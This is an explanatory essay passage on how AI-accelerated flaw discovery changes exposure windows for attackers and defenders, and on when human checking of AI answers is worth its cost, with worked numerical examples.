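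The French site Clubic reported in November 2026 that more than 100,000 software flaws had entered public records that year by the middle of the month, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Even at a steady 1.4%, 100,000 published flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 if the same share applied to 2025. The increase doesn't show that AI helped the attackers, who may have had more published flaws to choose from. Of the 442 flaws whose records credit Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had used. The usual rate would have produced about six, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

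Faster discovery can help attackers even when both sides have the same AI. Suppose each side needs 30 days to find a flaw. An attacker then needs 20 days to build an attack, while the defender needs 60 days to check the flaw, repair it and get users to install the repair. If both start on the same day, the attacker is ready on day 50 and the defender finishes on day 90, so the software is exposed for 40 days. Now suppose AI cuts the time to find the flaw and the time to build the attack to one day each. The attacker is ready on day 2, but the defender finishes on day 61, so the exposure grows to 59 days. If the defender could also cut the 60 days to six, the exposure would shrink to five days.

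A head start helps defenders too. In the same example, if defenders get the AI 60 days before attackers do, they finish the repair a day before the attack is ready. This supports giving defenders early access, as Glasswing does, but the argument fails if the repairs wait in a queue. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, compared with 90 days in June. A shorter deadline pushes maintainers to act sooner, but it also gives attackers the details sooner if maintainers can't keep up.

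Speed therefore probably favours defenders when one organisation can find flaws, fix them and install the fixes itself, as a company that runs an online service can. It favours attackers when volunteers write the fixes and millions of users have to install them. Defenders may gain more in the long run if they can search new software for flaws before releasing it, because they can then fix those flaws before attackers can exploit them.

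### Where people help and where they hold up the work

The value of a human check depends on how long it takes as well as how many mistakes it catches. Suppose an AI system answers one question a minute and is right 90% of the time, so it gives 54 right answers an hour. If a person spends ten minutes checking each answer and raises accuracy to 95%, together they give about five right answers an hour. The check is far too slow for sorting holiday photos, but it can be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis, where a mistake can do serious harm and the patient can wait ten minutes.

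People are most useful when they notice things the AI misses, as radiologists do, or decide what is worth attempting. In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and left the checking to Lean. Checking every line by hand would have taken years longer and probably wouldn't have improved accuracy.

People become the bottleneck when they have to approve many answers from a system already better than they are, or when an opponent won't wait. Security has both problems. OpenAI's agents and the flash crash showed how much can happen before anyone responds, and the ledger shows how quickly findings pile up when people have to confirm each one.

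Checking only the doubtful answers would save much of that time. If the person in the example checked one answer in ten, the pair could handle 30 questions an hour instead of five or six. This requires identifying the doubtful answers first. The Spanish mammography study suggests that AI can sort scans well enough for this, but GPT-5-mini's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes on Xu and colleagues' questions.
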